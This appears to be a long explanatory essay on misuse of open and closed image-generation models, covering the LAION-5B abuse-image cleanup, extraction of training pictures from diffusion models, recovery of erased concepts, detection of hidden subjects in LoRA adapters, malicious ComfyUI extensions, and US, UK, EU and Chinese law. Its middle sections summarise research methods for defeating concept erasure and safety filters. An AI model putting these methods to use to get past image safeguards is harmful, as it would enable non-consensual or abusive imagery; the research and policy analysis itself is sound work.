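LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material. LAION compared these with hashes of the pictures in its dataset, which it had calculated in 2023 to stop anyone from swapping the files behind the links, so it could remove suspect entries without opening them. It removed 2,236 links this way, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found (LAION, 2024). It also removed about 65 million other entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose descriptions contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries.

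LAION argues that 2,236 links is the upper limit, not the many thousands that others have claimed. Many of those links were probably dead, so fewer likely still led to abuse images. But the limit applies only to images the organisations already knew about, and Thiel had found new ones. Exact hashes also miss altered copies.

LAION had a stronger case when it objected to how it learned of the problem. Stanford had known for weeks or months, but LAION heard from a journalist one day before publication, and the links stayed online in the meantime.

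Cleaning the list did not change models that developers had already trained. Stanford's report recommended withdrawing them where feasible, and Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

Nobody outside Midjourney could audit its training data in this way, because the tools need the pictures or their hashes. Having the weights doesn't help, so outsiders can't audit the data behind Flux or Qwen-Image either, or tell how carefully the developers checked it, if at all. LAION-5B looks worse than secret datasets partly because outsiders could check it. An audit of public data can still reveal something about closed models, since Google confirmed using LAION's data for its first Imagen model, according to PetaPixel.

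### Recovering training pictures from a finished model

Image models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) measured how often this happened in Stable Diffusion and in Google's closed Imagen.

Researchers selected the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates from Stable Diffusion's 160 million training pictures. For each picture, they used its caption as a prompt and generated 500 images from different random noise, or 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite the different noise, they suspected that the model had memorised a training picture.

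They then compared the suspects with the real training pictures. For two images $a$ and $b$, each made of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, the distance is

$$\ell(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

A generated image counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The test found 94 copies, and checking by eye brought the total to 109. Most showed a recognisable person, and about a third came with an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

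The researchers recovered training pictures with about one in 3,200 of the captions they tried, even though they had picked the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. The result shows that copying happens, but an ordinary user would rarely see it.

For Imagen, the researchers tried only the 1,000 most duplicated pictures and recovered 23. This rate can't be fairly compared with Stable Diffusion's much lower one, because the Stable Diffusion test included pictures with far fewer duplicates. A second test gives a better comparison. The researchers tried to recover the pictures least like any others in the training data, and succeeded with three of 500 for Imagen and none of 10,000 for Stable Diffusion. They suspected that Imagen memorised more because it was larger and had trained for longer on fewer pictures.

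Six of the nine researchers worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Because Imagen's training data was secret, the researchers couldn't show readers the pictures they had recovered from it, and nobody else could repeat the test. Closed laboratories sometimes publish unflattering findings about their own models, but outsiders can't check the details.

Outsiders could try part of this attack on a closed service, since that part only requires generating pictures. Repeated near-identical results would suggest copying, but outsiders would need the original picture to prove it. Generating 175 million pictures for the test would cost about $1.6 million at $0.009 each, the price of Black Forest Labs' cheapest new model. The service's owner could also block the account.

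*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover training pictures from the fine-tuned models that people share online. Protections applied during generation don't prevent this, because someone with the weights can bypass them. Publishing a model fine-tuned on photos of a friend may therefore expose something close to the photos themselves.

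### Making a model forget

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a particular thing, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. Users of open-weight models can't remove this change as easily as they can switch off a separate content filter.

One early method, ESD, runs guidance in reverse. It trains the model to move away from the unwanted concept $c$ whenever the prompt mentions it, by minimising

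$$L = \left\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) - \big[\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})\big]\right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ are the original model's noise estimates with the concept and with an empty caption, and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the estimates for one value are 0.30 with the concept and 0.20 with the empty caption, and $\eta$ is 1, the edited model is trained to output 0.10. Other methods calculate a change to the attention weights directly or train a LoRA adapter to remove the concept.

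Erasing a concept from a diffusion model must also leave its other concepts intact. *Push-Pull* methods try to balance these two aims, for example by erasing Picasso's style but keeping Monet's. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that several earlier methods either erased too little or badly distorted what they should have preserved.

Thorough testing can often bring back concepts that developers have erased from a model. Developers have tried to make erasure resist reworded prompts, but according to *VisualErase* (2026), researchers have since recovered erased concepts without using text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that erasure was weakest when the tester had the model's weights, and that an extra step during generation helped considerably. A company could enforce that step on its own servers, but someone running the model at home could leave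 it out.

Shi, Wei and colleagues tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026). They compared the original and edited models to find internal signals that erasure had weakened, then added those signals back while the edited model was making a picture, without changing its weights or the prompt. For six of the 13 concepts, the table gives the share of pictures in which software detected the concept.

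| Erased concept | Original model | Edited models with the signals added back |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 81–100% |
| Cat | 100% | 10–81% |
| Nudity | 91% | 48–77% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 55–94% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0–25% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% |

Adding random signals of the same size usually had little effect, so the recovery wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. But the figures somewhat overstate the recovery. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to add the signals and reported the better result for each case. The software also counted as successes some pictures that showed only the object's texture or a part of it. Because the signals came from the original model, the test can't show how much information about the object the edited model retained.

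Erasing a concept can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone can download them. It makes more sense for a company to erase the concept before the first release, but even then, Shi and colleagues note, a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

### What an adapter was trained to draw

Sites such as Civitai rely heavily on uploaders to describe their own files. Someone who has trained an adapter on a real person can call it "portrait style 4" and post harmless sample pictures. A moderator could try a few prompts, but wouldn't know which name or made-up word makes the adapter produce that person.

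Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, published a way to find it in October 2026. They use the fact that a LoRA adapter responds to only a few combinations of its inputs. If $z$ is a word in numerical form, the size of the adapter's response is

$$\|BAz\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j \cdot z)^2$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction the adapter responds to, and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of that response. Along any one direction, a word with an alignment of 0.9 gets 81 times the response of a word with an alignment of 0.1. Words that align with the strongest directions are therefore good clues to what the adapter learned, and the software can calculate these alignments without generating any images.

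The SCOPE method combines promising words and word fragments into prompts and repeatedly improves the best ones. It then generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, using the same seeds with and without the adapter. It looks for prompts whose pictures with the adapter are consistent with each other, similar to those from the other shortlisted prompts, and different from the base model's. For an adapter of Brad Pitt, the selected prompt was mostly gibberish but included pieces of his name.

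Qiu and colleagues scored each result by its distance from pictures of the true subject, where 0 is best and scores up to 0.3 counted as a match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE averaged 0.114 for real people, invented people and anime characters. The best competing method that also started with no information averaged 0.383.

The researchers also tested two ways of hiding the subject. Training with a meaningless trigger word instead of a name roughly doubled the average distance, to 0.252. Training the adapter to spread its response over more directions worked even less well. Of the adapters that could still draw their subject afterwards, only 4% escaped detection.

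These results are impressive, but SCOPE was tested only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Flux has a different kind of network, so a moderator can't assume that SCOPE works on the Flux adapters that drove the increase in celebrity models on Civitai. The tests also didn't cover adapters made for sexual content, and Qiu and colleagues warn that an adapter can be harmful even if SCOPE finds nothing. A company that fine-tunes closed models for customers has an easier job because it can inspect the pictures they upload.

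### Malicious code in ComfyUI extensions

Installing a ComfyUI extension means running a stranger's code. In June 2024, 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reported that ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an extension that connected ComfyUI to language models, appeared to be stealing login details. The website vpnMentor examined the code and confirmed this. A group called NullBulge took credit and said it was protesting against AI art.

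The hacker used stolen logins from one victim, a Disney employee, to download about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from the company's Slack channels, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. The hacker, known as NullBulge, was a 25-year-old Californian who admitted getting into at least two other people's computers. The department described the malicious software only as an AI art program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identified it as the ComfyUI extension.

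Harmful code can also arrive through software that an extension relies on. In December 2024, someone slipped a cryptocurrency miner into two versions of Ultralytics, a package that the popular Impact Pack extension uses, so reading the Impact Pack's own code wouldn't have revealed it. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mining Virus Found in ComfyUI Impact-Pack Plugin* (2024) records that a public report on the extension's GitHub page alerted people to the problem. ComfyUI said the miner affected only Mac and Linux computers. The company updated its extension manager to warn users and keep them on a safe version.

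Comfy Org began building an automatic scanner after the LLMVISION attack. In its January 2025 security update, ComfyUI (2025) announced that it would post the scanner's warnings in a public channel where users could help check them. It also planned to phase out risky practices, such as code that runs whatever text a user supplies. One reader objected that existing extensions with such code would stay available for months.

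That October, a user published two malicious extensions disguised as image upscalers on Comfy Org's official registry between the 17th and the 19th. The scanner flagged them on the 21st, and a maintainer read the code and banned them that evening. People had downloaded them 790 times, according to ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*. A reader commented that one still seemed to be available through the extension manager.

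Attackers can sometimes exploit ComfyUI without tricking a user. In March 2026 the security company Censys noticed a folder filling up quickly on a server at a hosting company that tolerates criminals. The folder led Censys to a campaign against ComfyUI installations left open to the internet, of which Censys found more than a thousand, according to heise online's *ComfyUI servers*. If an installation had no exploitable extension, the attackers' software added a malicious one through ComfyUI's own manager, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

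Even extensions made without malicious intent can be dangerous. In November 2026, the American security centre CERT/CC disclosed a flaw in ComfyUI-Easy-Use that could let outsiders run programs on a user's computer without logging in, according to 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026).

Midjourney customers don't face this risk, because they don't install other people's code to use it. ComfyUI users get thousands of tools in exchange, and outsiders can inspect them and warn everyone. But most users probably never read the code. The extensions that Comfy Agent writes on a user's machine may get even less scrutiny, since they don't have to go through the registry.

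### What closed laboratories publish about their own tests

Closed laboratories also look for problems, and can do so before the public has access. According to the system card for Sora 2, the video model OpenAI released in September 2025, the company had outside testers try to get forbidden videos out of the model and used their findings to improve its safeguards. The card, which is OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, gives the percentage of unsafe videos the system stopped and the percentage of harmless ones it correctly allowed, for categories such as sexual content and violence.

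Publishing both is useful, because a system that refused everything would do perfectly on the first. But a high percentage can be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a service blocks 97% of forbidden requests, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from refusals and a company can ban them. The percentages also depend on which prompts the company chose for its test.

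While Sora 2 was available, outsiders could test which of their own prompts it refused. They couldn't repeat OpenAI's test without the same prompts, find out what the model would do without its filters, or check the training data, which the system card describes only in general terms. After OpenAI closed Sora in 2026, outsiders could no longer test even the refusals. Researchers can still run new tests on the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion.

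## Who can prevent misuse

Stability AI can't recall the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers, but it chose the model's training data. Other companies decide where people can find adapters and how they pay for them. Each of these choices can make misuse harder, and governments have begun to regulate several of them.

### Training data

A model that has never trained on nude pictures draws nudity badly, whoever runs it, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that still has some effect after people download the weights. Stability AI tried this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because a model that could make both was too dangerous.

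The filter used software that scored each training picture from 0 to 1 by the estimated chance that it was explicit. Stability AI removed pictures that scored above 0.1. If the scores were accurate, seven out of ten pictures with a score of 0.3 were harmless, but the filter removed all ten. It probably removed a much larger share of harmless photos of swimmers than of cars.

Many users were angry. Artnet News quoted one who asked on Discord, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Creative Bloq quoted a user who thought the person running the model should decide whether to make explicit pictures, and another who complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting".

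Users also found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, no longer had the effect they wanted. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that some suspected Stability AI of removing artists' work from the training data, which Mostaque denied. The fault came from a new text encoder rather than the filter. The company had replaced OpenAI's encoder with OpenCLIP, which had learned from different captions and responded less well to artists' names. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* pointed out that OpenCLIP's training data was public, so artists could check whether it included their work.

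The filter probably made pictures of people worse. In December, Stability AI released version 2.1 and acknowledged that the original filter had removed too many people. It had trained the model further with a threshold of 0.98 instead of 0.1. This admission is fairly good evidence, but the extra training could have improved the pictures by itself. Many users stayed with version 1.5, so the stricter filter had no effect on what they could make.

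A similar argument began in June 2024 over Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which often drew people with mangled hands or upside-down bodies. Users asked whether it was "supposed to be a joke", according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Stability AI admitted that the quality had fallen short, although its internal tests had rated the model above SDXL (The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*).

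Many users again blamed the removal of explicit pictures. Techzine reported this as speculation and noted that SDXL Turbo, which Stability AI had released the previous November, didn't have the same problems. A forum user called j4k3 thought the faults were typical of a base model that nobody had fine-tuned yet, and posted pictures of women lying in grass to show that the model could draw them. But j4k3 admitted to picking the best ones, so they are poor evidence of how often the model succeeded.

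Someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter, to settle the question. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Stable Diffusion 3. A group with its own data and training code, such as the Princeton researchers behind i1, could run one on a smaller model.

Filtering was only one reason for the poor reception. Businesses that used Stable Diffusion also feared new fees under version 3's licence, and some joined users who planned to build their own models. Still, both releases suggest that a developer can't force a safer model on people who already have an older one, and has to make the new model good enough that they want to switch.

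### The weights

A developer can also train a finished model to resist harmful requests, test it, and decide whether to publish it. Black Forest Labs described its precautions in the model card for FLUX.2 [dev], which it released in November 2025. The table compares the downloadable model with the company's own API.

| Precaution | Downloadable FLUX.2 [dev] | Black Forest Labs' API |
|---|---|---|
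| Training data | Filtered for explicit pictures and known child abuse imagery | Same approach |
| Further training against abuse | Several rounds, for text prompts and uploaded pictures | Same approach |
| Filters on requests and results | Supplied with the code; the licence requires users to run them or review pictures by hand | Run on the company's servers |
| Marks that identify AI pictures | Tools supplied | Added by the company |
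| Response to misuse | Requests to remove models or services | Can also ban the account |

The Internet Watch Foundation helped the company filter out known abuse imagery. Outside testers then tried to make the model produce child abuse images and sexual images of real people, using text alone and text with one or more reference pictures. The company trained the model further in response and commissioned a final test before release. The company concluded that FLUX.2 [dev] resisted such requests better than other leading open-weight models, but the model card gives no figures to show how large the difference was.

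People who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards that come with them. The API's advantage is therefore in the last three rows of the table, where the company keeps control after release. The company's main power over the downloadable model is contractual. It can threaten legal action against a business that runs FLUX.2 [dev] without filters, but would struggle to find out whether an individual does the same at home.

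Even so, training a model to refuse may be worthwhile. If the image editors that AI Forensics tested had refused to undress people, users would have needed another tool or the skill to change the model. That wouldn't stop an organised offender, but it could stop a teenager who had just heard about the tool at school.

Developers can also publish only part of a system, as MiniMax did with H3. The company can then restrict people who use its service to make 2K video, but not those who settle for the lower resolution they can make at home.

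### Services that run the model

Anyone who runs a model for other people can refuse requests, inspect finished pictures, keep records and close accounts. xAI could do all of this with Grok but acted late. A company that sells access to an open-weight model such as Flux through a website can do it too, because its users can't change the code on the server. Such a company is therefore still responsible for preventing misuse of its service, even though the weights are public.

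These checks have drawbacks. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all sexual deepfakes will also refuse some swimwear advertisements and medical drawings. The service's owner has to inspect private pictures, and the service may refuse to help a victim of abuse illustrate a memoir. People whose requests are wrongly refused have a good reason to move to an open model, where nobody checks what they make.

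### How Civitai came to ban real people

Most people download adapters rather than train their own, so the sites that host them have a lot of influence. Civitai allowed adapters of real people for its first two and a half years, until payment companies threatened its income.

Payment companies were once less strict. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe processed payments for sites that people used to make non-consensual AI porn, while refusing to serve sex workers.

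In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also made models of real people harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money from them (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Civitai still lost its card processor soon afterward, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

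On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The rule covered even private individuals and fully clothed pictures. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, which required the site to finish it that week. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

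Many users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July it also restricted celebrity and pornographic models because of pressure from payment processors. Other users moved to Hugging Face, where about 5,000 models reappeared. That is about one for every seven celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, although the two figures come from different datasets. Some of the other models probably moved to private groups or people's own disks.

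Hugging Face's rules ban sexual content that people use for harassment or create without consent. But 404 Media pointed out that a model of a real person doesn't have to produce sexual or unlawful pictures, so a moderator who applies the rules literally might leave the model up. Civitai's broader ban on models of real people is easier to enforce, because a moderator only has to establish that the model depicts a real person. It also removes harmless models, including those people made of themselves.

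Civitai's clean-up was incomplete. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review found that many old requests for deepfakes were still on the site, along with files users had made in response. But the ban on depicting real people had changed what the largest specialist site would accept, much faster than any legislature could have acted.

Payment companies could influence Civitai because it needed their services to pay for its computers. They have less influence over someone who shares files for free, and none over an adapter that is already on a laptop. They also make rules without public debate or a court that users can appeal to. They have a commercial reason to avoid anything embarrassing, so they may ban lawful erotic art along with abuse.

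### App shops

Apple and Google review apps before adding them to their app stores, and can remove an app for millions of phone users at once. This power is useful against simple "nudify" apps, whose users want to upload one photo and press a button. The companies have not used it consistently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of such apps in the two stores, and both companies then removed some.

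An app store can act against an app built on either an open or a closed model. It cannot control websites that people open in a browser, or ComfyUI, which they download directly. During the Grok scandal, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed available. Removing a big social network to stop one of its features is a much harder decision than removing an obscure app that offers only that feature.

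### The United States acts against images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to let people report such images. They must remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these rules.

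The law deals with pictures and videos, so it doesn't cover model weights or adapters. If someone uploads an adapter that generates images of an actress, along with a realistic nude sample picture, she can demand that the site remove the picture, but this law doesn't require the site to remove the adapter. It also doesn't cover someone who makes such pictures and shows them to nobody. Other federal laws already cover some AI-generated child abuse imagery.

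### Britain makes some tools illegal

Britain has gone further by acting against both the people who make such images and the people who supply the tools. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains that Parliament passed this law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok scandal. Later in February 2026, the government proposed a further offence for supplying the tools. Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) examined how that offence would affect human rights.

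That offence is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and came into force on 29 June. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images, and the maximum sentence is three years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so an adapter can count as one. A court has to ask whether a reasonable person would think the defendant supplied it for this use.

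Under that test, someone who uploads an adapter called "undress anyone" faces a serious risk of conviction. A company that publishes a general image model probably doesn't, because most people use such models for other things. An adapter of a named actress is a harder case, in which sample pictures, tags and the uploader's comments could all matter. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images, but the act doesn't list those steps.

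A site that stores users' files doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know a file was such a tool and promptly removes it on finding out. This is fair to a host with millions of files, but it also gives the host a reason not to check them carefully. If hosts had to use methods such as SCOPE, which can detect what an adapter was trained to draw, they would find it harder to plead ignorance.

The same act creates a stricter offence for tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse imagery. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and covers possession as well as supply, so police could act against an adapter on someone's own computer. The offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom, but it had not come into force by late August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A related change, which had no start date then either, will make it illegal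 to possess advice on creating such images. That could cover a saved guide or workflow, even if the person has no specialised model.

The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the tool offences apply to companies as well as individuals, and that the act introduces its own 48-hour rule for removing intimate images. Directors can be personally guilty if a company commits a tool offence with their consent. The offences also cover what British nationals and companies do abroad, but a foreign uploader who has never been to Britain is much harder to prosecute.

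### The European Union asks what safeguards a system had

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that a new ban under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

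The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the duty on providers, the people or companies that offer a system. They break the law if the system is intended for this purpose. They also break it if all of the following are true:

- such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result
- getting them takes no "significant technical modification"
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

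An image editor that undresses people when a user simply asks seems to meet the first two conditions. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The regulation's introduction suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering results and responding to reports. Black Forest Labs describes taking similar steps for Flux.

The hardest question for open-weight models is what counts as a significant modification. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures probably counts, but a regulator could reasonably argue that loading someone else's adapter doesn't, because it takes only a few clicks. If courts agree, publishers of base models will have to consider how easily other people's adapters defeat their safeguards.

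It is also unclear when a bare file of weights falls under the ban. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like an interface. A Hugging Face Space is closer to a system than an adapter is. The act applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, even for free, so a hobbyist who uploads an adapter may fall outside it. Lawmakers did expect the ban to reach some open releases. The act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, and under the regulation, authorities should consider how a developer released a system when they judge what corrections are reasonable.

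People who use a system to make such images also break the ban, but the act doesn't apply to purely personal use. If a student makes a sexual picture of a classmate at home, that is therefore a matter for national criminal law.

The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. Despite the public anger about Grok, many of the pictures that people asked it to make showed women in bikinis, which this ban wouldn't cover.

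The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) explains that the new regulation extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which may not deter one whose whole business is digitally undressing people.

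The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, criticises another gap that still lets companies export AI systems the act prohibits within the EU.

### Marking AI pictures and videos

Governments also want people to be able to recognise AI media. A generator can attach a note (metadata) to the file that identifies the picture as AI-made, or change the pixels slightly to hide a watermark that other software can detect. Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file. A watermark can survive some changes, but the one that early versions of Stable Diffusion added became unreliable if someone resized or rotated the picture.

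Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. MiniMax published H3's weights on 3 August, too late for the extension, but its licence excluded the EU.

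China's labelling rules, which have applied since 1 September 2025, divide the work more widely. Services that generate media must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible or audible one on content that could mislead people. Social networks must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the only evidence is the uploader's statement or the platform's detection software, they must say that the content is possibly or probably AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must ask developers about labelling before accepting an app.

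A Chinese service may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility. The service must then keep records for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or providing tools to do so.

Both sets of rules are easiest to enforce against hosted services. The EU's duty applies to the provider of a system, so it may cover a company that publishes weights together with software to run them, but it probably doesn't cover someone who publishes only an adapter. China requires those who offer a service to the public to add labels. That requirement doesn't seem to apply to someone who only publishes weights, but a person who uploads an unmarked video generated at home must still declare that it is AI-generated.

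Missing marks can also mislead people. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the pictures on a website come from AI, and a fraction $m$ of those still carry a mark. If genuine photos never carry one, the chance that an unmarked picture came from AI is

$$P = \frac{a(1-m)}{a(1-m) + (1-a)}$$

If half of all pictures come from AI and 80% of those carry a mark, the chance that an unmarked picture came from AI is 17%. If only 20% carry a mark, the chance is 44%. It is higher still for the pictures that matter most, because people who want to deceive others have a reason to choose tools that don't add marks.

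Marking AI-generated images and videos is more useful against political hoaxes than against sexual deepfakes. A voter who learns that a video is fake may ignore it, but a schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

### How far each law reaches

The table shows how the main rules apply to someone who publishes a general model or an adapter made for abuse. Some entries are predictions, because courts have had little time to interpret the newest laws.

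| Rule | Who has the duty | General model's weights | Adapter made for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Not covered | Not covered, but sample pictures can be |
| UK offence on tools for intimate images | Makers and suppliers, and hosts once they know | Probably not covered | Covered |
| UK offence on tools for child abuse imagery | Makers, suppliers and owners, and hosts once they know | Not covered unless made or adapted for this | Covered once in force |
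| EU ban | Commercial providers, and people who use a system professionally | Possibly, if safeguards are poor | Possibly, especially as part of a working app |
| EU marking rule | Providers of systems | Possibly, with software to run them | Unlikely |
| China's labelling rules | Services, platforms, app shops and users | Not covered without a service | Not covered without a service |

### Should governments restrict the release of weights?

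Supporters of restrictions argue that publishing weights is irreversible, while the owner of a closed model can block a new kind of abuse the next day. Police and hosting sites usually act only after someone has made an image and the victim has suffered, so supporters say it would be better to check the model before release.

Their opponents reply that old models won't disappear. People can still run Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a ban on new releases would take better tools from film-makers and researchers while offenders kept the ones they had. A ban in one country would also do little to stop people there from downloading models from another, just as H3's licence probably does little to stop people from downloading it in the places it excludes.

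This reply is fairly strong for still images but weaker for video. The 2022 version of Stable Diffusion couldn't have produced the realistic abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2025. Each big improvement in open-weight models can enable a new kind of abuse. The jump in celebrity adapters after Flux was released suggests that something similar can happen even with still images.

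Opponents of restrictions would rather act against sites that distribute tools for abuse and people who misuse models. This leaves lawful users alone and can be efficient, since a small number of uploaders made a large share of Civitai's celebrity models and a few sites hosted most of them. British law now takes roughly this approach, because it depends on what a tool is for rather than whether its weights are public.

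Supporters of restrictions can answer that specialised tools are becoming less important. People can misuse a general editing model without an adapter made for that purpose, so a site may have nothing to remove. When one site stops hosting a tool, others also take it up, as Tensor.Art and Hugging Face did after Civitai changed its rules. The offenders who most concern child-protection groups already avoid public sites.

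A removal is still useful when it leads to a move to a new site, because each move loses some casual users. Grok's history suggests that casual users respond strongly to convenience. The police will have to deal with determined offenders who have offline models whichever policy a government chooses for future releases.

Requiring tests before release is a compromise between banning new models and allowing unrestricted publication. Developers could check whether a model undresses people or sexualises children on a plain request, and delay the release until it no longer does. Black Forest Labs already commissions tests like these, so the requirement is practical for a company of its size. A hobbyist who retrains a model with a donor's money would find it harder to meet.

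Testing whether a model can generate child abuse imagery is also legally risky, because the test may create illegal material. The EU regulation allows such testing where national law provides a defence for it. Governments that want small developers to test their models would have to make that defence clear or pay an authorised organisation to do the tests.
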